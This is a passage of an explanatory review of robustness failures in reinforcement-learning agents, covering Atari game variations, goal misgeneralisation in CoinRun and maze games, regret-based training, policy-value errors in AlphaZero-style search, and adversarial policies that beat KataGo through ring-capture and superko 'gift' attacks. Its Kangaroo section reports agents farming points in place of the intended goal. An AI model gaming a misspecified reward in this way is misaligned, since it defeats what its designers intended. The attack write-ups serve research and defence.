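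They tested DQN, three of its successors (C51, M-DQN and i-DQN), PPO and IMPALA. The agents had trained only on the original games, for 200 million frames each. The main comparison covered 17 games and 32 variations, with 30 episodes of each version per algorithm. To combine games with different scoring, the researchers used the normalised score

(A − R) / |H − R|,

where A is the agent's score, R the score of random play and H that of a professional game tester. Every algorithm did markedly worse on the variations overall.

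For the human comparison, people recruited online were each given one of 15 games. After 10 to 15 minutes of practice, they played the original for 15 minutes and then one variation for 15 minutes. They received £7 plus a bonus of up to £3 based on their scores. The analysis included 128 of the 160 participants, leaving out those who had stopped playing or reported technical problems. Average scores rose sharply in 11 games and noticeably in two more. They fell slightly in Bank Heist and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man.

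| Change to the game | People | DQN | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stops after returning the ball | −15 → −12 | 19 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 18 → 36 | 27 → 0 | 33 → 35 |
| Frostbite: ice floes line up and don't move | 1,373 → 7,540 | 5,431 → 198 | 281 → 0 |
| River Raid: player can shoot only when an obstacle is unavoidable | 2,407 → 13,223 | 14,030 → 757 | 17,421 → 1,656 |
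| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 8 → 10 | 123 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Space Invaders: shields move three pixels | 238 → 287 | 4,173 → 475 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 997 → 674 | 4,232 → 602 | 3,652 → 631 |

IMPALA was the best of the pixel-based agents. Its average score across the variations stayed above the professional testers' level, although it lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games that people also played. Blüml and colleagues suggest that its data collection method and smoother policy updates may help, but didn't test this. Agents sometimes scored higher when a game was simplified. When the flying enemies in Star Gunner stood still, IMPALA's score rose from about 167,000 to 878,000.

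The object-centric agents, which receive objects or their outlines instead of the raw screen, also lost less. SCoBots had the smallest overall drop, at 20%. Colour changes hardly affected these agents, as one would expect when the input includes the boxer's position but not its colour. Changes to the rules affected them more. One agent that saw only the outlines of objects scored 96 in Boxing with either colour of boxer, but its score in Freeway fell from 33 to 0 when the cars stopped.

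### What the human comparison can support

The comparison with people is imperfect, partly because the participants had little skill for the variation to disrupt. They had only fifteen minutes of practice and averaged −15 in the original Pong, where random play scores about −21. Their improvement to −12 is well within the uncertainty of the two averages, and some of it may come from practice, since everyone played the variation last.

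People also had information that the agents lacked. The study's sample instruction page, for Freeway, stated that the aim was to get a chicken across the road and that all the cars had stopped. The agents had to work out both facts from pixels and reward. The study therefore compares human beginners who had been told about the game with specialist agents that had not. This is a fair test of whether the agents cope with the change, but a poor measure of the gap between human and machine intelligence, although the paper's title presents it as one. The main comparison also included no agents that used look-ahead search or a language model.

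Some of the drops have nothing to do with misleading cues, and Kangaroo is the clearest case. The player is meant to climb to the top floor and rescue a young kangaroo, but punching the monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so agents learned to stay there and punch. When the monkeys were removed, PPO lost its source of points and its score fell to zero. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse and colleagues also trained PPO directly on the version without monkeys and coconuts, and it still scored zero after ten million frames. This version is easy for people, but the algorithm apparently never found the way up. The original agents had done what they were rewarded for, so the fault was in the reward. Designers call this reward misspecification, whereas in goal misgeneralisation the reward may be correct.

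Training agents on the variation is a good way to separate these cases. In Ms. Pac-Man, the 2024 PPO agents scored 2,312 in the original maze and 456 in a new one, while agents trained in the new maze scored 2,228 there. As in Pong, the algorithm could learn to play the modified game.

*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) extends this result with more than 45 Atari games rewritten from scratch, which lets researchers change things that memory edits can't reach, such as the position of the ladders in Kangaroo. The team trained PPO on 15 of the rewritten games and tested it on modified versions. Its performance dropped again, and improvements were rare. The team overlaps with the earlier one, so this isn't an independent replication, and it covers only one algorithm. Still, it makes it unlikely that the earlier drops were side effects of editing the console's memory. The rewritten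 games also run much faster. Training on 100 million steps from pixels takes less than an hour on one graphics processor, so researchers can look for a shortcut and retrain the agent on the same day.

### Skilled play towards the wrong goal

In the Atari tests, it is often hard to tell whether an agent has lost its skill or is using it for something else. The Pong agent, for example, may have lost the ability to return the ball, or it may be competently following paddles instead. Langosco and colleagues proposed a definition that separates the two cases based on which explanation makes the behaviour more probable.

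Let τ be a trajectory, meaning the sequence of states and actions in one episode. They compute its probability in two ways:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

p_agt(τ) is the probability of a trajectory τ if the behaviour comes from an agent pursuing some reward function R. p_dev(τ) is its probability if the behaviour comes from a "device", a policy d that isn't aimed at any goal. The weights η are the prior plausibility of each reward function or device. A policy shows goal misgeneralisation if, in the new environment, it earns little of the intended reward and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ), on average, across its trajectories.

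They tested this on a small grid. One policy kept walking to where the goal had been in training, and its trajectory was millions of times more probable under the agent explanation. Another policy had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point moved, so the device explanation fit better. The calculation requires a list of possible goals with a probability for each, and it quickly becomes intractable in larger games. In practice, researchers look for a simple goal that fits what the agent does and then try to rule out alternatives.

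The platform game was CoinRun, part of the Procgen set. Its levels differ in layout, so an agent can't succeed by memorising moves. The only reward was 10 points for the coin. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (*CoinRun*, 2023) later repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels. In 50,000 test levels with the coin in a random place, their agent picked it up 59.13% of the time. This was only slightly more often than a crude policy that only ever moved or jumped to the right, which got the coin 55.50% of the time because the coin is often on the way. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

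In the keys-and-chests game, an agent collects keys in a maze and uses up one to open each chest. Only opening a chest earns a reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where every key was useful, then tested them in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agents went out of their way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. Sometimes an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory at the corner of the screen.

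Langosco and colleagues point out two reasons an agent might learn to collect keys even though it was never rewarded for them. Keys come up more often than chests are opened, and in training more keys reliably led to more reward. They generally expect agents to learn a substitute goal when it is easier to learn than the intended one, either because it depends on simpler features or because it gives more frequent feedback.

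CoinRun also showed that two parts of the same agent can learn different substitutes for the intended goal. PPO trains a policy network with the help of a value network. The value network rated positions at the end of the level highly, with no discernible difference when a coin was visible, and its estimates peaked when the agent stood next to the final wall. To test whether the policy network had learned the same thing, the researchers made the wall permeable. If the agent were trying to reach the positions that its value network rated highest, it should have stopped at the wall or come back to it. It ran straight through in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall. The policy network had apparently learned to move right, while the value network had learned to assign high values to positions near the wall. Moving right led to the wall in the training levels, so the difference did not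 hurt the agent's performance there.

### Which goal an agent settles on

When several goals fit an agent's training, which one it learns isn't random. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so colour counted for more than shape.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied such preferences on a larger scale by training 108 agents to find objects in mazes. Twelve agents trained on a single target, such as a red cross, and the others trained on one target and then on a second. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first.

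The training did not specify how to choose between two objects, but the choices were consistent enough to summarise with one score per object. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the rest. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of the earlier result. The cross was the most influential feature and black the least, so whether shape or colour matters more probably depends on the particular shapes and colours involved.

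Agents also still valued the features of their first target after training on the second. If the two targets shared a feature, its value grew, and the agent learned less about the new feature than it otherwise would have. For example, an agent trained to find red diamonds and then red crosses may attribute most of the reward to red. Swapping the order of the two stages could change the final preferences considerably.

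This shows that retraining on a new goal needn't remove an old one, but the set-up partly explains the result. In these experiments, the second stage contained only the new target, so an agent that would still have chosen the old one never had the chance to do so and lose reward.

### Why more of the same levels doesn't help

Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain why more training can't correct goal misgeneralisation if it uses the same kind of levels. They call a level *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the substitute goal is also optimal for the intended one. CoinRun levels with the coin at the far end are an example. An agent that always gets to the end as well as possible already earns the maximum reward in these levels. A policy that looks for the coin can't earn more, so the reward doesn't steer training towards it. More levels of this kind may make the agent better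 at jumping, but it would still earn the same reward for pursuing either goal equally well.

Most real training sets probably contain a few levels that separate the intended goal from the substitute. Suppose these levels make up a share α of the training set, and returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent that perfectly pursues the substitute goal loses at most 1 in each of these levels and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most α. Training is never perfect, so if it only gets within ε of the best possible average return and α ≤ ε, an agent with the wrong goal can count as fully trained.

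The same agent can do very badly in use. If a share β of the levels it meets there separate the goals, and it loses more than C in each by pursuing the wrong one, its average loss is more than βC. As an invented example, if α and ε are both 1%, β is 100% and C is 0.5, the agent loses at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.5 in use. The theorem shows only that this can happen, and whether it does depends on what is easy for the network to learn.

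### Choosing levels by regret

The agent therefore needs more levels in which the two goals require different actions. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced the problem. But designers often don't know which substitute goal to guard against, so they can't tell which levels to add.

Standard training maximises average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead use minimax expected regret, in which an adversary picks the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible play. The agent trains to make this worst shortfall, or regret, as small as possible. An agent that ignores the cheese in a maze and runs to the corner has high regret whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary picks more of those mazes, even if they were rare at first.

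Their guarantee follows if the agent can see which level it is in. A single policy could then play every level optimally, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every level. Its average regret therefore cannot exceed ε, however the mix of levels changes and whatever substitute goals there may be.

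Real training methods only approximate this. The researchers compared two of them with ordinary training on randomly drawn levels. The first stores levels with high estimated regret and replays them. The second, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the stored levels. They used three maze games. In one, the cheese is usually in the corner, in another it is usually on a dish, and the third is a version of keys and chests.

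With ordinary training, agents pursued the wrong goal in the corner and keys-and-chests games until about 10% of the training levels separated it from the right one. In the dish game, about 1% was enough. So the 2% that worked in CoinRun isn't a general rule. Training for much longer helped only slightly in the dish game. The regret-based methods all learned to go for the cheese in the corner game when only 1% of levels separated the goals. With exact regret values, ACCEL performed well in all three games at every non-zero share of these levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

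To calculate exact regret, however, the researchers had to solve every maze with a separate algorithm. A more realistic method estimates regret by subtracting the agent's current average return in a level from the best return it has ever achieved there. In keys and chests, this estimate was so misleading that ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. Agents rarely earn a high return by chance when chests are scarce, so estimated regret can be close to zero in the levels where true regret is highest.

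The method also needs levels that separate the goals. When the training set had none, replaying training levels didn't help, though ACCEL could still succeed if its edits could create them. The reward must also be correct in these unusual levels, where a designer is most likely to have overlooked something.

Armstrong and colleagues took a different approach to CoinRun, using a proprietary algorithm called ACE. Their agent looked at 50 levels with the coin in random places, without receiving any reward there. From these images and its earlier experience, ACE formed two hypotheses about what the reward was for, which corresponded to getting the coin and reaching the end. A person could then choose between the hypotheses by looking at one picture for each. After further training on its own estimate of the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of the test levels, compared with 59.13%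 for the standard agent. When nobody chose and the agent pursued both goals equally, it got the coin in 65.42%. Because ACE had seen levels of the test kind before the test, these results show only how an agent might adapt to a change after encountering it.

### Did the data ever specify the intended goal?

One could object that the CoinRun agent made no mistake, because its rewards fit "reach the end of the level" just as well as "get the coin", and only the designers knew which they meant. Armstrong and colleagues similarly say that the training data do not determine the intended goal and that the AI picks the simplest goal that fits. Langosco and colleagues accept that the failure is unavoidable in such a case unless the learner's built-in preferences happen to match the designer's.

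The objection is right for training sets in which the goals always coincide. However good the agent was at learning from reward, it could not have learned what the coin was for. A person might guess correctly, but only by drawing on other games in which coins are worth collecting. The human participants in the Atari study also had information beyond the reward, because their instructions told them the aim of the game. It would be more accurate to say that the designers left the goal ambiguous than that the agent misunderstood it.

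The objection doesn't cover all the evidence. In the corner and keys-and-chests games, standard training still produced agents that pursued the substitute goal when up to several per cent of the training levels rewarded the intended goal over it. Langosco and colleagues also placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner of the maze, so that running to the corner was no longer a perfect strategy. Agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. In these cases the data did specify the goal, but the penalty for getting it wrong was too small or too rare to correct the agents.

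Pong is even further from a case of missing information, because the reward always depended on where the ball went, and the ball was on the screen. In the normal game, an agent could use either of two nearly interchangeable cues, the ball or the opponent's paddle. The paddle lags slightly behind the ball, but apparently not by enough to make an agent that relies on it miss very often, so the difference became important only when someone stopped the paddle.

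## How search hides errors in policy and value networks

The Pong agent acted directly on its network's output, so its reliance on the opponent's paddle affected the score as soon as the paddle stopped moving. AlphaZero runs a tree search before every move, and the search can override its networks' mistakes. The search makes the program much stronger, but it also allows the policy and value networks to contain large errors that hardly affect its results.

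### How a good move can go unexamined

Each simulation works its way down the tree by following, at every position, the move with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √(total visits) / (1 + N(a))

Here N(a) is the number of earlier simulations that followed move a from this position, and the total is the sum of these counts over all moves. Q(a) is the average value of the positions those simulations reached. P(a) is the policy network's probability for the move, and the constant c sets the weight of that probability. A move with few visits and a high probability gets a large bonus. The bonus shrinks as the move's visits accumulate, so the search gradually relies more on the value estimates and less on the policy network.

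They can take over too late to help. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the policy network gives one move a probability of 0.9, and the positions behind it have averaged 0.6. The move actually loses, but the search hasn't found out why. A different move would save the game. The policy network gives it a probability of only 0.0005, no simulation has tried it, and the program counts its Q as 0 until one does. With c = 1.5, after 1,600 visits to the favoured move, the saving move scores

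0 + 1.5 × 0.0005 × √1,600 = 0.03

and the favoured move about 0.63. If the favoured move's average stays at 0.6, the search first tries the saving move after roughly 640,000 visits. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move in training. One try may not be enough, either. If the value network rates the new position at 0, the search won't return to it until about 2.6 million visits.

The search stops favouring a wrong move much sooner if it finds the refutation, because that move's average value then falls and other moves overtake it. A mistake therefore usually lasts only if the policy network rates the right move very low and the value network also overrates the wrong move or underrates the right one.

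These figures depend heavily on how a program values unvisited moves. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, gives unvisited moves a separate starting value in place of Q. In the example, a starting value of 0.5 would bring the first try of the saving move forward to about 21,000 visits, and a value of −1 would delay it to about 4.6 million. The random noise that AlphaZero adds in training can also help, but it would have to raise the saving move's probability to about 0.015 for the search to try it within 800 simulations. Leela plays its matches without noise.

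*Chess AI* (2021) describes a composed puzzle with a forced checkmate that Leela missed after searching 60 million positions. Leela spent 92.5% of the search on a capture and 7.4%, or more than four million positions, on the check that begins the mate. But the mate involves a sacrifice by the side that is already behind in material, and the line doesn't look good until the search has covered all of it.

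### Two outputs that can contradict each other

AlphaZero's loss has one term for the value estimate, (z − v)², and another for the policy, −π · log p, but none that compares v with p. The outputs still tend to agree in positions that come up often, because both targets come from the same games. In rare positions, little prevents the policy network from favouring a winning move while the value network predicts a loss.

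Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues named this contradiction policy-value misalignment in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023). They trained AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe, a four-by-four version of it, and Connect Four. All three games are solved, so a program can work out the correct value of a position.

In ordinary tic-tac-toe, AlphaZero soon played optimally against a perfect opponent. But a check of every legal position found a noticeable group in which its value estimate had a squared error above 3.5. Confidently predicting a loss in a won position gives an error of nearly 4. The errors were largest in positions that AlphaZero had rarely or never visited in training. In many of the misjudged positions, the policy network still picked the winning move.

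The optimal play came from the whole program, including its search. In his thesis, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen (2023) describes AlphaZero's failures as present in its policy and value networks but hidden by the search.

To measure misalignment, Grupen and colleagues turned the value estimates into a second set of move probabilities, π_v, by looking one move ahead:

π_v(a) = exp(v after a) / Σ_b exp(v after b)

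They compared these with the search's move probabilities, π_p, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ π_p log(π_p / π_v). The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows the more they differ.

One weakness of the measure is that π_v can't strongly favour any move, because values lie between −1 and 1. If one of the seven columns in Connect Four wins and the other six lose, perfectly accurate values give the winning column a probability of only 0.55. The divergence from a player who always chooses that column is then 0.59, although the two outputs don't contradict each other. This may help explain why a version of AlphaZero that trained from random tic-tac-toe positions, and had very accurate values, still showed high misalignment. Grupen and colleagues instead take that result as evidence that accurate values don't guarantee alignment. The measure is more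 useful for comparing networks on the same positions than for judging a single network.

### Training the outputs to agree

Grupen and colleagues' remedy, VISA-VIS, makes two changes to training. The agent sometimes chooses its move from π_v instead of from the search, so value errors affect which positions it reaches. It also creates rotated, mirrored and colour-swapped copies of each position and adds to its training data the copy whose value estimate differs most from the original's.

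In tic-tac-toe, this cut the share of positions with a squared error above 3 to 0.6%, about a seventh of AlphaZero's share. The average error in positions outside the agent's training experience fell from 1.44 to 0.64.

The larger games have too many positions to check them all, so the researchers had AlphaZero play 100,000 games against itself, forcing it to choose the moves its search rated lowest. This led to unusual endgames, from which they kept the positions with a squared value error above 1. There were 10,241 such positions in four-by-four tic-tac-toe and 52,768 in Connect Four. On these positions, VISA-VIS reduced the average error from 2.63 to 1.20 in tic-tac-toe and from 2.36 to 1.29 in Connect Four. Misalignment fell by 76% and 56.5%, respectively.

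These gains probably overstate the typical improvement, since the researchers chose the positions because AlphaZero misjudged them. The remaining errors are also large, and their average of 1.20 is still above the researchers' threshold for a badly wrong estimate. The method also needs a game with symmetries. Silver and colleagues didn't use symmetric copies of positions for chess, where pawns move in only one direction and castling differs between the two sides of the board.

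### Nim, where partial knowledge hardly helps

In Nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player can play perfectly by writing the heap sizes in binary, one above another, and counting the ones in each column. If all the counts are even, the player to move loses against correct play. Otherwise, some move makes them all even, and that move wins.

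Nim heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9 are 0001, 0011, 0101, 0101 and 1001 in binary. From left to right, the columns contain one, two, one and five 1s. Removing seven counters from the heap of nine leaves 0010 there and changes the column counts to 0, 2, 2 and 4. These are all even, so the move wins.

The winning rule in Nim depends on parity, meaning whether a number is odd or even, and changing a single digit reverses the parity of its column. Ignoring one small heap can therefore leave an estimate no better than a guess, whereas a chess estimate that ignores part of the board is often still roughly right. *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) used Nim to test whether AlphaZero-style training can learn such a rule. An impartial game is one in which both players have the same moves available. The agent used an LSTM, a kind of network that reads its input in sequence, with separate policy and value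 outputs.

| Heaps at the start | Possible positions | Simulations per move | Positions the value network judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 3,840 | 50 | 90% |
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 | 46,080 | 60 | just over 60% |
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13 | 645,120 | 100 | about 50% |

The policy network followed the same pattern. It found winning moves much more often than chance with five heaps, but hardly more often with seven. Yet the training losses kept falling, and the agents' ratings against their own earlier versions rose, although the seven-heap agent's rating eventually stalled. Someone watching only these figures would have thought the agents were learning steadily.

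Zhou and Riis call an agent a champion if it gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, and an expert if it finds the best move in every position that can arise. The five-heap agent was much closer to being a champion than an expert. At the start of the game, its policy network assigned a probability of 97.9% to the winning move, which is to take the whole heap of nine. In the position worked through above, which has two fewer counters in the heap of seven, it assigned 97.4% to a losing move.

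This table shows how much of the search went to the only winning move in that position and in a six-heap position with heaps of 1, 3, 3, 5, 4 and 10.

| Simulations | Five-heap position | Six-heap position |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.56% | 4.68% |
| 256 | 0.39% | 1.17% |
| 1,024 | 0.09% | 0.29% |
| 65,536 | 0.0015% | 53.7% |
| 4,194,304 | 0.00021% | 99.1% |

In the five-heap position, these shares amount to one visit to the winning move in the first 65,536 simulations and about nine in four million. The value network must have badly underrated the resulting position, because a high value would have made the search visit the move again soon. The value network correctly rated the policy network's top move as losing, but that didn't help, since every move the search had explored well looked bad. Fewer than 3,000 different positions can arise from this one, so the failure has little to do with the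 size of the game.

In the six-heap position, the value network overrated a losing move, and the search visited the winning move only three times in its first 1,024 simulations. A longer search corrected the mistake.

With seven heaps, the policy network spread its probabilities almost evenly across the opening moves, and the value network rated every resulting position close to 0. This gave the search little guidance, so it had to rely on finished games, which lie too many moves ahead for it to explore all the possibilities. Taking 7 counters from the heap of 11 wins, and so does taking 11 from the heap of 13, but after four million simulations these moves had received 1.15% and 0.65% of the visits. An equal split among the 49 legal moves would have given each about 2%.

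### Is parity really the obstacle?

In one of two control experiments with five heaps, Zhou and Riis replaced the networks with tables that store a separate entry for every position. The policy table chose correctly about 80% of the time, roughly twice as often as the policy network, while the value table was about as accurate as the value network. The training method was otherwise the same, so this is good evidence that the policy network had trouble generalising between positions.

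The other control gave each player their own heaps. The agent learned this game within ten rounds of training. But the best strategy is now just to take one counter at a time, so the change removed much more than the need for parity.

The experiments don't establish a general limit on self-play. The networks were small, training used at most 100 simulations per move, and Zhou and Riis acknowledge that they didn't test other promising architectures or newer versions of AlphaZero. In *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, Riis (2024) proves that no network of a certain restricted kind, with a fixed number of layers and limited precision, can play Nim perfectly on boards of every size, but the proof doesn't cover ordinary networks.

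Riis also shows how much the input can matter. He trained networks on a million Nim positions with 20 heaps, each labelled with its winning moves. A network given only the current position chose a winning move about 8% of the time, while one also given the previous position eventually did so more than 99.9% of the time. The previous position always had even counts in these examples, so the second network only had to cancel out the opponent's last change. That's much easier than working out the parity of the whole board. Riis doesn't show that an agent could discover this method through self-play.

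The trick may not carry over to other games. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained agents on Chomp. Each move in Chomp removes a square from a grid together with everything below it and to its right, and the player who has to take the top-left square loses. On a 9-by-10 board, a standard agent playing against itself chose winning moves 61% of the time when one existed, compared with 48% for an agent that saw the last three positions. A move can remove a large block of squares, so comparing two boards doesn't reveal a simple change to cancel.

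Kong and colleagues' agent did much better when they added a loss term that rewarded the policy network for agreeing with a perfect solver. On a 10-by-11 board, it then made no mistakes in 60 games from the normal start, but it still chose wrongly in 6 of 35 cases from random positions. In Connect Four, the share of moves that matched the solver's choice rose from 79% to 85%, but every game still had at least one mismatch. Some of these may be harmless, because the solver prefers faster wins and a slower winning move counts as a mismatch. The method also requires a solver, which leaves little need for the agent.

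### When a corrected error still does harm

Errors in the networks arguably don't matter as long as the search corrects them. An opponent faces only the moves AlphaZero plays, and the policy network only has to point the search in a useful direction. Training even depends on the search being better than the policy network. Schrittwieser and colleagues found a steady gap between MuZero's play with and without search in Ms. Pac-Man, and this gap allows the search to keep improving the policy network.

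Disagreement between the policy and value networks can also help search correct mistakes. Zhou and Riis gave Leela a chess position built to work like Nim. The policy network assigned a 50% probability to a losing pawn move, but the value network rated the winning move at 0.81 and the losing one at −0.63. The search switched to the winning move within three positions. The mistake would have been harder to correct if the value network had also rated the losing move higher.

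The reply is correct when the search fixes an error within the number of simulations the program uses. In the six-heap position, the search had found the winning move by 65,536 simulations, but the agent used 60 per move in play. More search reduces errors only gradually. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) tested whether Leela's evaluation of a position agreed with its evaluation after its own recommended move. Increasing the search eightfold, to 3,200 positions, reduced failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

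Errors that the search misses also get into the training data, through the search's visit shares and the results of self-play games. Kong and colleagues checked their agents' games against the solver and found that in Connect Four, the player in a theoretically lost position won 14% of the time. A network that trains on such a game learns to rate the lost position as won. Helping the policy network with the solver didn't reduce this figure, which was 17% for that agent.

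*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes how such errors can sustain themselves. To save computing time, the developers of a chess program left the last part of very long games out of the main training data and searched those positions only briefly. The program then often failed to convert winning endgames before the game reached its maximum length. For these unfinished games, training used the value from a brief search in place of a result. The unreliable targets made the networks worse at endgames, which led to more unfinished games. The developers fixed the problem by restoring full searches and returning the endgame positions to the training data.

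Whether an error matters also depends on who chooses the positions. Self-play may rarely reach the positions where the networks are wrong, but an opponent can aim for them, as people and programs have done to beat superhuman Go programs. Grupen and colleagues suggest that policy-value misalignment contributes to those defeats, though they didn't test this. Search offers even less protection when the program plans with a learned model, since the model can be wrong about what a move does. If someone uses the value network on its own, for example to evaluate a position quickly, search doesn't correct its errors.

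## Why Go programs stay beatable after retraining

Opponents of superhuman Go programs know how to deliberately create positions that the networks misjudge. Researchers have studied this most closely in KataGo, an open-source program that trains by self-play, much like AlphaZero, and normally plays far better than the best humans. KataGo's developers have trained it against one such weakness since December 2022, but newly trained opponents have repeatedly exploited that weakness.

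### Capture, liberties and rings of stones

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a board, usually 19 by 19. Adjacent stones of the same colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and a player captures the whole group by filling the last of them. A cyclic group forms a closed ring around some of the opponent's stones.

The website *Adversarial policies in Go* describes how an attacker can exploit such a ring. The attacker first builds a group and lets the program surround it, then surrounds the program's ring from the outside. The program could still save the ring by capturing the stones inside it, which have few liberties, but it plays elsewhere until the ring is lost. It usually loses the game as a result.

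### A weak player that beats KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes the discovery of this attack in 2022. The researchers trained an adversarial policy, an agent whose only purpose is to make a particular opponent play badly. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, which required running the network on arbitrary positions but not seeing its weights. The adversary started from random weights and first faced weak early versions of KataGo, then stronger versions with more search.

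The first adversary got KataGo to pass while behind on points, which ended the game. The attack worked only when KataGo used little or no search, and the researchers stopped it completely with a hand-written rule against passing too early. They then trained a second adversary against the patched program, and it discovered the cyclic attack. The table shows the second adversary's results against KataGo without the patch. A visit is one simulation in the tree search.

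| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best humans. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The adversary used only 600 visits, and more search didn't help it.

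Yet the adversary is bad at Go. Tony Wang, a novice player and one of the researchers, beat it convincingly. *Human games* notes that the adversary was at a disadvantage in this match because it was still using KataGo's network to predict Wang's moves. But novices also beat it when the team put it on a public Go server for a month. Since it loses to novices, it can't be beating KataGo through general skill and must be exploiting a specific weakness.

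For most of a game it went on to lose, KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99%, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the attack from the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, which would normally make a professional unbeatable. Other superhuman programs share the weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the adversary was again predicting its opponents' moves with the wrong network. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits.

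### Starting self-play from hand-made positions

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of self-play games from hand-made positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent as players found more examples. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 50 games against the retrained network, even when KataGo used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against retrained networks, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

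*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence after more retraining and also tested two new defences. Against KataGo's network from December 2023, another version of the cyclic adversary won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. In February 2024, KataGo's main developer, David Wu, added positions from this attack to the training games, and by May the same adversary's win rate had fallen to 3%.

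Tseng and colleagues then trained one more adversary, which led KataGo to build a larger, oblong ring. The adversary won 75% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. In their summary, they also report a 92% win rate for a retrained cyclic attack on this defence, but don't state how much search KataGo used. The results with stated visit counts are more informative because the win rate depends heavily on search.

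### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also looked for attacks that don't need a ring. They trained one adversary against the December 2023 network, starting from a version of the original adversary saved before it had found the cyclic attack. The new adversary won 91% of games when the network used 512 visits, although they estimate that the network is already superhuman at 64.

This attack depends on superko, a rule against recreating an earlier board position. KataGo needlessly plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two stones. Normally KataGo could capture one stone in return, but here that would repeat an earlier position. Because KataGo can't recapture, an adversary group that was effectively dead survives. A person could avoid this by not offering the two stones.

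KataGo had trained with the superko rule, and one of its network's inputs marks the moves that the rule forbids. But Wu found that the network's outputs in these positions didn't vary with the version of the rule in force. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, he notes that similar shapes are common in ordinary games, where a different order of moves makes them harmless. His best guess is that the network overgeneralises from those games. The network receives the information it needs to avoid the mistake, but that information has almost never made a difference in training.

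Wu describes the gift as a blind spot of two or three moves in both the policy and the value outputs. Search can correct a blind spot that short fairly easily, and the adversary's win rate fell sharply once KataGo used more than about 1,000 visits. Wu also retrained KataGo with examples added to the training games, and the adversary then lost all 200 of its games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

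### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-made positions can cover only attacks that someone has already found. Tseng and colleagues' second defence therefore alternated between training KataGo and training its attacker, starting with the 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, KataGo trained on 82% self-play games and 18% games against the latest adversary. The adversary then trained against the improved KataGo.

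KataGo quickly learned to beat each adversary in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and it kept beating the earlier ones. But after nine rounds, the last adversary still won 59% of games against the final network at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

The researchers also trained two adversaries against the final network, without access to the intermediate versions. These won 81% and 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% when it used 4,096. The adversary with the 91% win rate did equally well when its own search was cut from 600 visits to 64, so the adversaries' wins didn't come mainly from searching slightly more than KataGo.

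All these adversaries used rings, which varied in size, position and the stones inside them. Human players would barely notice most of these differences, and a human who knew how to stop one attack could almost certainly stop the others. KataGo's training didn't generalise this way. It also made the program slightly worse at ordinary Go. At 4,096 visits, the final network lost 66% of its games against the network it had started from.

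### Replacing the convolutional network

KataGo and the other vulnerable programs all seem to have used convolutional networks, in which each layer combines information only from neighbouring points on the board. Information about a distant stone has to pass through many layers. A ring of stones can stretch across much of the board, so this design seemed a plausible cause of the weakness.

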